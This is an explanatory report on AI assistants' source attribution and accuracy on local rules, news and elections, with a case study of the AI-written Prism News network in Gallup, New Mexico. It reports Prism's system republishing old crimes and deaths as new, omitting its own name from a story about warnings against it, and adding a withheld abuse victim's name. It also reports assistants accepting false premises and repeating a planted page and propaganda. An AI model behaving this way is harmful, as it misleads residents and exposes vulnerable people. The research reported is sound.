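Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The others will know whose account they are reading only if the answer names the source. For example, a neighbour who asks about an arrest needs to see "police say", and if a newspaper found the witnesses, its name would tell the neighbour whom to ask about them.

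Bridgman and Owen (2026), two researchers at McGill University, measured how often assistants name news outlets. For *AI News Audit*, they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on Canadian news in February 2026. In one test they switched off web search, so the models had only stored knowledge, and asked about 2,267 stories from the previous two years. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about events before their training ended. Of those answers, 92% gave no source.

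When the models did mention a news outlet in this test, they were usually telling the user where to look because they couldn't answer. They made 6,845 recommendations of this sort, about nine times the 761 cases where they named an outlet as the source of a claim.

The other test is closer to how people use assistants for recent news. Bridgman and Owen took 20 articles from each of seven Canadian outlets and asked assistants with web search switched on about each article's subject, in ordinary words and without naming the outlet. They recorded whether the answer included reporting specific to that article, whether it linked to any Canadian news site and whether it named the outlet that published the article. They also tried questions that named the outlet and asked for sources.

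| Assistant | Included the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet | Named the outlet when the question did so and asked for sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 1% | 86% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 16% | 97% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 6% | 95% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 7% | 74% |

The headline in Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) called all four bad at crediting news outlets and ChatGPT the worst, "at least in this study", but the ranking depends on the measure. ChatGPT named some Canadian source in 54% of its answers, more than any of the others, while Gemini did so in only 2%. ChatGPT may often have drawn on another source's coverage of the same events and credited that source. This is honest, but the newsroom that did the original work gets nothing. In the researchers' small manual check, Claude gave facts from the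 Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall but credited them to Toronto Life, which is free to read.

The low figures for naming the outlet are partly a result of the test's design, because each answer had to name one particular outlet, even if several had covered the story and the model had read only one of the others. The high figures in the last column slightly overstate the models' ability, since a model could score by repeating a name already in the question. They show that assistants can name newspapers, but not that they can reliably work out which one to credit. Bridgman and Owen's claim that the lack of names is a design choice is better supported. An assistant that has just opened a page can identify the site it came from, and its maker could have it include the name.

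In an interview for Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026), Bridgman suggested that the links are mostly "a credibility building exercise". Few readers open them, but their presence makes an answer look well supported. The same column mistakenly says that 82% of answers from web searches had no attribution. That figure comes from the test without search. With search switched on, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site.

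The audit covered only national news, and AI models did much of the marking. The test without web search included the companies' cheaper models and their most capable ones, but the full test with web search used only the cheaper ones. A smaller trial of web search with the more expensive models gave broadly similar results for naming sources. It is harder to judge whether the findings apply to local papers, because national stories usually appear in several places. Paywalls made little difference for the same reason, with answers including distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones.

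If a town's only newspaper puts its report of a council meeting behind a paywall, there may be no free version for an assistant to find. If the paywall works, the report would stay out of the assistant's answer, which would then have to come from the council's website. Some models in the audit, however, cited paywalled pages directly.

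## How accurate assistants are on local rules, services and news

An assistant can link to the right council's website and still get the answer wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need questions with verified answers. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compiled 4,097 such questions about government rules and services in the United States, Canada and Australia, and gave them to ten AI models that could search the web.

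Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions from 576 official web pages, a third each from federal, state or provincial, and local government. The questions covered public safety, economic affairs, health and social benefits, and many were about details a resident might act on, such as fees, deadlines or eligibility. Two people with experience of public-sector AI then checked every question against its page and threw out about 6%.

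Each question has eight possible answers, and more than one can be right. A model scores only if it picks exactly the right set. For example, someone who needs a criminal record check in Australia can apply through an accredited organisation or through a police agency. A model that picks only one of the two gets no credit, just like a model that picks neither. With 255 possible combinations, lucky guesses hardly affect the scores.

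Five volunteers from the researchers' own circles answered 150 of the questions, using any search engine and taking as long as they liked, and averaged 92.67%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.28% on the full set and 77.33% on the volunteers' 150. Five people is a small group, and most residents would spend less time searching. But the volunteers' scores were close together, and the 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Among the models that the companies' apps used by default, GPT-5.2 Chat got 68%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63% and Gemini 3 Flash got 62%.

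### Federal, state and local questions

On average, the ten models got 65.6% of the federal questions right, 62.6% of the state or provincial ones and 56.7% of the local ones. Average accuracy varied less by country, from 59% in Canada to 63% in the United States. The gap between local and federal scores differed widely among models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher.

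Liu and colleagues suggest that training data contain less about local government, and that the GPT models make up for this by searching more. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of the federal questions and 93% of the local ones. Their explanation can't be complete, since Haiku searched for almost every question at every level and still had the largest fall in accuracy. The local questions may also be harder in themselves, but the study gives only an overall score for the volunteers, so we can't tell whether people found them harder too.

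Accuracy depends heavily on how a model searches. In a separate trial, the researchers ran one search per question, using its exact words, and gave the model the top three results. This raised average accuracy by less than one point over no search. When the models could choose their own search terms, try again and retrieve up to ten pages, the gain was ten points. Someone who asks about water bills needs the model to search well, because the council's page may use quite different words.

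### Finding the page and reading it

To find out why answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues retested each model on the questions it had got wrong, with search switched off and the correct page supplied. A model that failed again had misread the page. If it succeeded, they checked the log of its first attempt to see whether it had searched and whether it had found that page.

| Type of failure | First attempt | With the right page supplied | Average share of failures |
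| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search bypass | Did not search | Correct | 34.5% |
| Retrieval failure | Searched but did not find the page | Correct | 37.6% |
| Grounding failure | Found the page but answered wrongly | Correct | About 25% |
| Comprehension failure | Any of these | Still wrong | About 2% to 5%, depending on the model |

The first two types add up to 72.1%, so in most failures the model never saw the page the question came from. Better searching would probably fix a smaller share of errors, because a model that skipped the search might not have found the page anyway. Another model might have found the same fact on a different page and misread it, which this method would still count as a retrieval failure.

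The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 28% of the local questions, and in 93% of its errors overall, it either didn't search or didn't find the right page. DeepSeek V3.2 searched nearly every time, but in almost half of its failures it had already found the right page, so a better search engine would do little to prevent them.

In one comprehension failure, GPT-5.4 had the text of the Australian government's page on childcare subsidies. Under the rule on that page, a child at secondary school who needs supervision can qualify if they are 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated this rule correctly but then picked the wrong multiple-choice options. A parent who read its explanation would have learned the right rule, so this kind of test can make an assistant look less accurate than it is. It can also overstate accuracy, because real users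 don't supply a list that includes the right answer.

All ten models used the same search tool, Exa, instead of the one in each company's own product, so the scores are a fair comparison of the models but don't show exactly what a ChatGPT or Gemini user would have seen. Newer models have since replaced many of the ten and would probably do better, so 78% is best taken as a figure for early 2026.

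A more serious limit for news deserts is that every question had an answer on an official page. The researchers chose pages with plenty of useful content and discarded thin ones. The study also counted large cities as local, and one of the experts choosing pages went through the City of Toronto's pages on snow clearing. The test is a good guide to how accurately assistants answer questions about permits and benefits in places with a well-kept website, but it doesn't cover questions such as how the council voted on Tuesday when the minutes haven't been posted.

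### News from the past day

The Stanford-led study that counted chatbots' links to the BBC, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), also checked whether the chatbots' answers were right. It used 2,100 questions, 150 a day for two weeks in February 2026, drawn from each day's stories on six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and offered five possible answers. Six chatbots answered the questions using their own search systems.

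Four of the six assistants answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little. These scores are very good for questions about events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier. On a similar test in 2022, the best systems got about 60%.

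Gemini 3 Flash scored 62% on CIVI, where it seldom searched and had to select every correct answer from eight options. On another test, where it used Google's own search and each question had one correct answer among five options, it scored 95.6%. Scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Suzgun and colleagues removed the list of possible answers from one day's questions in April and used three AI models to mark the replies. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, with drops of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get, but it may still be too high because the test questions gave the date and described their subject exactly.

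### From Hindi news to small-town news

The chatbots averaged 79% accuracy on the Hindi questions, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. They wrote Hindi fluently, but they often failed to find the Hindi story and took their answer from an English source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English sources gave 10% to 12% for a different period and a different group. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

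The gap was also larger because the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages. BBC Hindi's mix of stories widened it too, because it carries more about local affairs, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on these subjects in every region. Hindi was still behind when the researchers compared only stories about education, so the language remained the main problem. But the weakness on local subjects would also affect an English-speaking town.

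Small-town news should be harder for chatbots than BBC news. Facts in a BBC story usually appear on other sites too, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 85% and 90% of the answers right even though they almost never linked to the BBC. A story in a small weekly may not appear anywhere else. The chatbots also have a lot of background information about the people and places in national news. With search switched off, they still got 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions right, when guessing would have scored 20%. They would have much less information about the members of a rural school board.

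The errors suggest the same. Suzgun and colleagues used AI models to sort all 1,497 of them. In 39%, the chatbot had found too little relevant information or none, and these cases were concentrated among very local details and little-known names. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. For a small town, that could easily be a page about the next town or last year's budget.

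A chatbot dropped or misused a qualifier, such as "proposed" or "enacted", in only 23 of the errors. This is the mistake in the water-rates example, where the assistant reports the proposed 15% rise as the council's decision. The low number is encouraging, but these questions came from published news stories, so the outcome was usually available. An assistant has far more opportunity to make this mistake when the only document is an agenda.

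The chatbots also drew on different sources to answer the same questions. Grok 4 relied heavily on the BBC in every region except India. GPT-4o mini relied on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions, and Claude often cited Aaj Tak, an Indian news outlet, for Hindi ones. In four of the six regions, Claude was the only chatbot that never cited the Guardian. A person who asks two chatbots about national news may therefore get answers based on different reporting, which makes the second a useful check on the first, though an imperfect one, since chatbots from all four companies made similar mistakes in Hindi.

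### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian stories. They also added a sixth possible answer, that there was not enough information. One question was about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the BBC had described the nine people who died.

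The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 got 70% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

The scores probably exaggerate the harm to ordinary users, because the researchers designed the questions to trick the chatbots. One question attributed a percentage to the wrong organisation, and a chatbot that answered with the correct percentage got no credit. Claude detected 78% of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway. A user who saw it point out the mistake would at least have had a warning. Still, an assistant that accepts a question's premises can make a rumour look like a confirmed fact.

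Suppose a resident reads in a Facebook group that the council has raised water rates by 15%, and asks an assistant why. If a newspaper has reported the real figure of 9%, the assistant has a source that contradicts the 15%. If no newspaper has covered the increase, the assistant may find only the agenda, which seems to confirm the 15%.

### Official advice and voting rules in 2024

Two years before these tests, chatbots could be badly wrong about local rules. Liu and colleagues recount how New York City's MyCity chatbot told small businesses that they could fire workers who reported harassment, told restaurants that they could safely serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and gave bad advice on housing. A shopkeeper could reasonably have taken this as official guidance because it came from the city's own service.

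Assistants did no better on voting rules. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in early 2024 in which election experts and others rated 130 answers from several AI models. A majority of the testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the country.

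By early 2026, clear errors of this kind had become much rarer. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. Google improved partly because, around 2 February, it began to answer many election questions with a list of links and no summary. That doesn't explain ChatGPT's improvement, though the second round covered three states instead of six.

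An assistant with a zero error rate could still make serious omissions. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 89% of its answers about races for governor, but States United did not count this as an error because the people it named were really running. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more, accounted for much of the problem. The voter in CNTI's interviews who asked about mayoral candidates also got an incomplete list at first.

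### The 2026 midterms

Researchers tested assistants much more heavily before the elections of 3 November 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states in June. They prepared full answers from official sources beforehand and marked a model's answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, for example by missing a step and having their ballot rejected. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and about 12% were outdated or wrong.

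One question was about Arizona voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file. They have five calendar days after the election to fix it. Five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days, which could lead a voter to miss the deadline and have their ballot rejected. The old rule was presumably still on many web pages, and the new one applied only to elections from 2024 to 2026.

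The models also did better when the question mentioned the exact rule. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this number, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained what happens without it. A voter who has never heard of the number would be unlikely to ask about it.

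Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives interim results from a larger project by Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit. The analysis used questions suggested by Google's autocomplete, so the wording was closer to what people type. In an October sample from seven AI products, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

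*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a slightly better result from Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University. Accuracy was mostly between 92% and 95% for answers about who could vote, and when, where and how. These three tests suggest that between one in twenty and one in seven answers about voting were wrong or out of date. The difference may come from the choice of states, questions and assistants as much as from the marking. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures are probably worse than a national average.

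Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher figure from May. In a test by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The test covered news and politics more broadly, so it doesn't measure how often assistants got voting rules wrong.

Accuracy differed greatly between assistants. In Gardner's figures, Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th district that were later than the real ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. De la Fuente and colleagues independently found a similar gap. GPT-5.5 answered accurately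 and completely 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time. On BBC news, however, Claude had done better than GPT-5, so the assistant that is best on voting rules may not be the best on news.

Answers in Spanish were worse than those in English in all three midterm projects. In the June test, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete, mostly because the Spanish answers left things out. In Gardner's results, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Greene found no such drop in Chinese, so the gap isn't simply between English and all other languages.

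The most local of the election tests checked whether chatbots could identify the congressional district for a particular address. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes how the Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to identify the district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they were right in only about four cases in ten.

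Wilkins' article calls the 48% an error rate, but failing to find a district does less harm than naming the wrong one. A voter who gets no district can still look it up, whereas one who gets the wrong district may study candidates who aren't on their ballot. A good answer would send the voter to the state's official lookup tool. ChatGPT already does something like this for polling places. In States United's tests, it mentioned the state's election website in 88% of answers about where to vote, but in only 34% of answers to other questions.

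Few people may have received these answers, since Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The elections were also an unusually easy test, because officials, charities and journalists publish a lot about how to vote in them. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that assistants may do worse on less prominent civic matters, especially as local journalism declines. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with Democracy Works, a voting-information group, to improve their assistants' answers before major national elections, but De la Fuente and colleagues think this leaves primaries, local elections and elections in other years less well protected.

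## False local reports that nothing contradicts: Prism News in Gallup, New Mexico

When someone asks an assistant about a flood or a robbery in a small town, the only page that matches the question may be false, whereas an assistant asked how to vote can usually find a correct page. In July 2026, an automated news site published several such false pages about Gallup, a small city in New Mexico near the Arizona border. AI writes and publishes the site's articles with little or no human editing.

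### From the last daily paper to the flood

Gallup's daily paper, the Gallup Independent, closed in February 2026 after more than a century, having earlier cut back from six issues a week to four. Lohmann (2026) reported for the news site Source New Mexico, in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding, they say an AI news*, that Prism News, a network of AI-written sites, had launched a page for McKinley County, which includes Gallup, the previous October. By July the page had about 7,400 followers on Facebook. Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* reports that Prism said it covered 84 counties. It quotes Metzger, who runs Medill's count, as suspecting that recent newspaper closures had drawn the company to some of them. In Gallup, though, Prism arrived about four months before the daily closed.

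The Israeli start-up behind the network did not publicise it until 26 May 2026. In its announcement, Prism Media (2026) cited Medill's 2025 figure of 213 news deserts and described itself as "built to address that gap". It argued that a rural county of 30,000 people brings in too little advertising to support an ordinary publisher, and that AI lowers costs enough to make serving one worthwhile. The first claim is a fair account of why small papers fail, but AI mainly reduces the cost of writing articles rather than the cost of reporting.

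Local news was only part of the network's business. Its more than 200 publications included ones for bonsai growers, sourdough bakers and employees of the accounting firm KPMG. Media Bias Fact Check's *Prism News* lists several local pages, including ones for San Francisco and Miami-Dade, which are not news deserts.

On 18 July, Prism reported that robbers had beaten two women at Gallup's Walmart, one of the main places in town to buy groceries. The robbery had happened on 3 March 2020, a date Prism gave further down in the article. The article got about 250 shares and dozens of comments on Facebook, most of them complaining about security at the store. Gallup's police chief, Erin Toadlena-Pablo, told Lohmann that she didn't know where Prism had got the story.

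Heavy monsoon rain then flooded streets and damaged homes, and a large water main broke. Meanwhile, Prism ran a story about a woman drowning in floods, but she had died in a different flood the year before. City officials said the new floods had not killed or injured anyone, but Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, said the story had led people to believe the woman had died in them.

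City officials met about the floods and the broken main, and at the same meeting they decided to warn the public about Prism. The police department posted advice on Facebook to rely on "verified sources and/or official government channels". That advice is good for finding out whether a neighbour has drowned, but less useful for judging how well the city maintains its drains, because the city would be assessing its own work.

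Prism also covered the warnings, in an article titled "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation". The article cited Source New Mexico's report and mentioned a similar warning in the Gallup Sun, the town's weekly paper. According to Straight Arrow, it never told readers that the outlet in question was Prism. Source New Mexico's report names Prism repeatedly, so the system had the name in its source material and left it out. A filter that removed the company's name could explain the omission, and so could a careless summary.

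### How an old event becomes today's news

Prism did not explain either story, so any account of how an old event became a new article is partly guesswork. *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (Spin Class, 2026) contains the company's fullest description of its system. Daniel Koren, who handled partnerships for Prism, said the company used licensed AI search tools and public data to gather facts from several independent sources, then wrote a completely new article around the angle its system rated most useful to readers.

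Prism's sources in northern Michigan were mostly local newsrooms. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) describes a Prism article about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, that summarised a story by the local outlet UpNorthLive. Nobody from Prism had spoken to Ezell. Gallup had much less reporting to rewrite. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the Poynter Institute's digital media literacy project and had been following Prism across the country, told Lohmann that the McKinley County articles seemed to come largely from Facebook posts.

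An old Facebook post can resurface when somebody shares or comments on it. A post about a drowning in last year's flood also matches a search for "Gallup flood" about as well as a new one does. A daily paper publishing several flood stories a day would probably have pushed the old post well down the results. With few new pages, the old post may appear near the top, and the system then gives it a new headline and publication date. Metzger told Straight Arrow to expect this wherever a model has little to draw on, because it will pull in events from years ago and cannot tell how old they are.

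This explains the drowning story better than the robbery story. Prism's system printed the date of the robbery, and comparing that date with the current one would have been enough to stop the article. The shortage of fresh pages may explain why a six-year-old crime was available to the system, but publishing it as news was a failure of Prism's own checks.

The date in the article also did little to limit the damage. Mahadevan pointed out to Interlochen Public Radio that people on Facebook mostly see a picture, a headline and a line of text, and can't tell whether the site behind them is credible. Anyone who shared the robbery story without opening it would have missed the date.

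### Who was checking

Prism said in an AI disclosure quoted by Interlochen Public Radio that "individual articles are not hand-edited before publication" but that people supervised each publication as a whole. It warned that the system could misspell names, put dates in the wrong order and miss context. According to Media Bias Fact Check, Prism promised on its About page to check facts automatically across several sources and give each article a quality score.

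A rough calculation suggests that employees could have done little to check the stories. Interlochen Public Radio found that the site for Grand Traverse County published two to six local stories a day. At that rate, 84 local sites would have published 168 to 504 a day. Prism Media had four employees, so each would have had 42 to 126 local stories to read daily, plus everything on the hobby and workplace sites. The automated check was also weakest where the company claimed its sites were most needed, because comparing sources doesn't help when there is only one.

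Prism therefore depended on outsiders to catch its errors. Interlochen Public Radio found Prism articles that put Traverse City in the wrong part of Michigan, misstated what the state spends on sending children elsewhere for mental health care, and gave the wrong reason for a recall petition against a prosecutor. Prism corrected several stories after the station contacted it. According to Spin Class, Prism also had to remove the name of an underage abuse victim, which it had somehow added to its story after the station had deliberately withheld it.

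Koren told Spin Class that in an AI system each correction can become a lasting improvement. This is an advantage over a chain of small papers, where an editor in one town learns nothing from a mistake in another. But somebody has to notice the fault and report it, and until then it can affect every site in the network.

Gallup still had people who could notice a false local report. Metzger does not class McKinley County as a news desert, because it still has the weekly Gallup Sun and two public radio stations. (One of them, KSHI in Zuni Pueblo, got 95% of its revenue from federal funding, according to an analysis that Straight Arrow cites, and Congress cut that funding in 2025.) In May, Prism reported that the city council had deferred action on 29 April on a proposed data centre. The Sun, which had reported the story first, gave the date of the vote as 28 April.

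A one-day error matters little in a story about a data centre, but it could matter to somebody counting the days left to appeal against a decision. Nothing in Prism's article would have made a reader doubt the date. In a county without a paper like the Sun, only the council's records would have shown the mistake, and few people would have thought to check them.

Nobody has measured how often Prism was wrong. The known errors are good evidence of the kinds of mistake it made, but we can't estimate an error rate from them because they come mainly from two of its 84 counties, where reporters or officials looked for them.

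Prism's sites went offline on 13 August, according to Spin Class's *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026). *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (Howard, 2026) quotes the message that replaced them, in which the company announced that it had "completed our initial experiment" and suspended all activity. Links to past articles also disappeared from the Facebook pages. Nota, another AI company that targeted news deserts, had closed its news sites in the spring after Axios and Poynter found dozens of plagiarised quotes, phrases and photos on them.

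Closures like these may not deter others, because starting again takes so little money and time. Prism's lead investor, Flex Capital, generally invests $500,000 to $2 million in companies at such an early stage. When Spin Class asked Mahadevan how long it would take him to build a network of Prism's size, he guessed "maybe a day".

### How one page can supply an assistant's answer

A false page can also mislead people who never see it on Facebook. Suppose a Gallup resident had asked an assistant, a few days before Lohmann's report, whether anyone had died in the flooding. Cities announce deaths, but they don't always publish a page saying there were none. Prism's article about the drowning contained most of the words in the question, so a search could easily have ranked it highly, and the assistant might have reported the death without naming Prism. After Lohmann's report came out on 27 July,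 the same search could have found a page that contradicted the story. The data void may have lasted only a few days, but that was when people most wanted to know whether anyone had died.

Early in 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fill a data void by posting an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article cited a contest in South Dakota and put Germain first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear. Germain said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claims within 24 hours.

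Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism. The other assistants' answers sometimes included a note that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, after which they seemed to treat it as serious. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anybody had searched for the subject before, so one page could easily dominate.

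The test with the invented contest showed that one new page on a little-visited site can be enough to make an assistant repeat a false claim. It can't show how often this happens, and it was an extreme case because no other page on the subject existed, whereas police, city and state officials were all talking about the Gallup floods. The test also suggests that an assistant may accept what a page claims about itself, which is a concern when an automated news site advertises fact-checking that outsiders can't see.

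Businesses have found the same weakness. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, told the BBC that a company can publish a list of the best products, rank itself first and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. A roofer in a small town who did this would have even fewer competing pages.

### What a test of Russian propaganda adds

The best measurements of data voids come from research on Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was publishing so much in order to influence AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shortage of better pages was a more likely explanation for the repeated claims.

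They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts based on false claims. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. For the data void explanation, it mattered which prompts had produced those citations.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
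| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

If Pravda had gained a general influence over the chatbots, they should have cited its sites for the broad claims too. At the average rate, those three prompts would have produced about eight citations, but they produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly cite Pravda when they can find little else on a subject.

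The researchers' explanation is plausible, but their test can't fully separate the effect of a shortage of good pages from the effect of a close match in wording. The specific prompts contained names and details from Pravda's own stories, so a search might have found those stories even if better pages had existed. The researchers also used only three broad prompts, which is very few no matter how often they repeated them.

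Data voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, but usually with some sign that the claim was unverified or disputed. Finding a bad page and repeating its claims as fact are separate failures, and a chatbot can be prone to one without the other.

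*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also gives reason to doubt NewsGuard's figure. It examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine and found only two links to the Pravda network, although 18% of the answers cited some source attributed to the Russian state. That share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The wording of a question can therefore lead an assistant to cite a bad source as well as to accept a false detail.

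These rates can't be carried over to local news. Journalists and fact-checkers have written extensively about Russian propaganda, and a chatbot can draw on that work when it adds a warning, but almost nobody fact-checks a story about a Walmart in Gallup. On the other hand, few people who run automated local sites are trying to spread propaganda, and many of their articles will be accurate copies of other people's reporting.

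### Whether assistants have repeated such errors

The reporters who investigated Prism don't describe an assistant repeating any of its errors, but they don't describe asking an assistant about them either, so a case could have gone unnoticed. Koren told Spin Class that most of the sites had very little traffic and that Google had not yet indexed many of them. An assistant that relied on Google's index could not have found the unindexed sites.

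In the closest documented case, NPR found before the midterms that ChatGPT had cited a network of sites that looked like local news but promoted Democratic candidates. But NPR objected to the concealed campaigning, and did not trace a factual mistake from an automated site into an assistant's answer.

Search engines pick up some faulty AI-written local news. Montezuma County, in Colorado, warned residents about incorrect AI-generated summaries of its commissioners' meetings. The Journal's *Montezuma County warns residents of AI-generated misinformation* quotes the county's spokesperson, Vicki Shaffer, saying that obviously AI-generated articles about the county arrive through a Google alert. The county isn't on the list of Prism's local pages, so Prism was probably not the only source of such material. Some AI newsletters work from public records, which are a much better starting point than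 Facebook posts, but a search engine may not distinguish articles based on records from those based on posts.

Each step from a false local page to a false answer has therefore happened somewhere, but nobody has documented the whole sequence for an automated local news site. Researchers could have tested for this sequence by asking several assistants about Prism's known errors while its pages were online. Those pages are now gone, so researchers would need to test another network before it closes.

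### When the second source is also AI-written

People who doubt an assistant's answer can look for a second source, but this helps only if that source got its facts independently. Human journalists and editors also copy from one another, as they did in Gallup. Straight Arrow, Spin Class and Media Bias Fact Check all relied on Lohmann's report for the robbery and the drowning, so their articles add little independent confirmation. Media Bias Fact Check credits two outlets, but one had republished Lohmann's report, and the details taken from the other match Lohmann's. Straight Arrow's summary also states that both events had occurred years earlier, although the woman had drowned only the year before.

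AI-written newspaper articles make it even harder to tell which sources are independent. Russell and colleagues (2025) audited 1,500 American newspapers and found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles. Suzgun and colleagues, who cite the audit, add that newspapers rarely disclosed this and that the articles were disproportionately common in smaller, local outlets. So where people have the fewest papers to compare, those that remain are more likely to use AI to write their stories.

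The 9% measures AI use, not errors. A reporter may have gathered the facts and used a model only to draft a few paragraphs, and an editor may have checked the result. Since newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, the audit presumably had to identify it from the text, which is never completely reliable. Even if the figure is right, people wrote most of the articles without AI.

The danger is greatest when a newspaper's model and a reader's assistant use the same web page as a source, because both may misread it in the same way or repeat a mistake already in it. The Gallup Sun could correct Prism's date for the council vote because it had reported the story itself. If the Sun had used a model to rewrite Prism's article, both outlets would have given the date as 29 April, and a resident who compared them would have been more certain of the wrong date.

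## Summaries of public meetings and chatbots built on a newsroom's own reporting

Prism's software rewrote whatever it found online, apparently including old Facebook posts. AI can add more to what residents know when it works from a good record that few people have time to go through. Civic Sunlight, a start-up in Maine, does this by turning public meetings into free email newsletters.

The founders, Tom Cochran and David Mortlock, had moved to the Maine coast and found it hard to follow their town's government. The meetings were online, but few people will sit through hours of video to hear about one road. When Cochran asked officials in Belfast, Maine, whether reporters covered the council, they remembered about four doing so 25 years earlier but said none did now, according to the Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024).

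### From a recording to a newsletter

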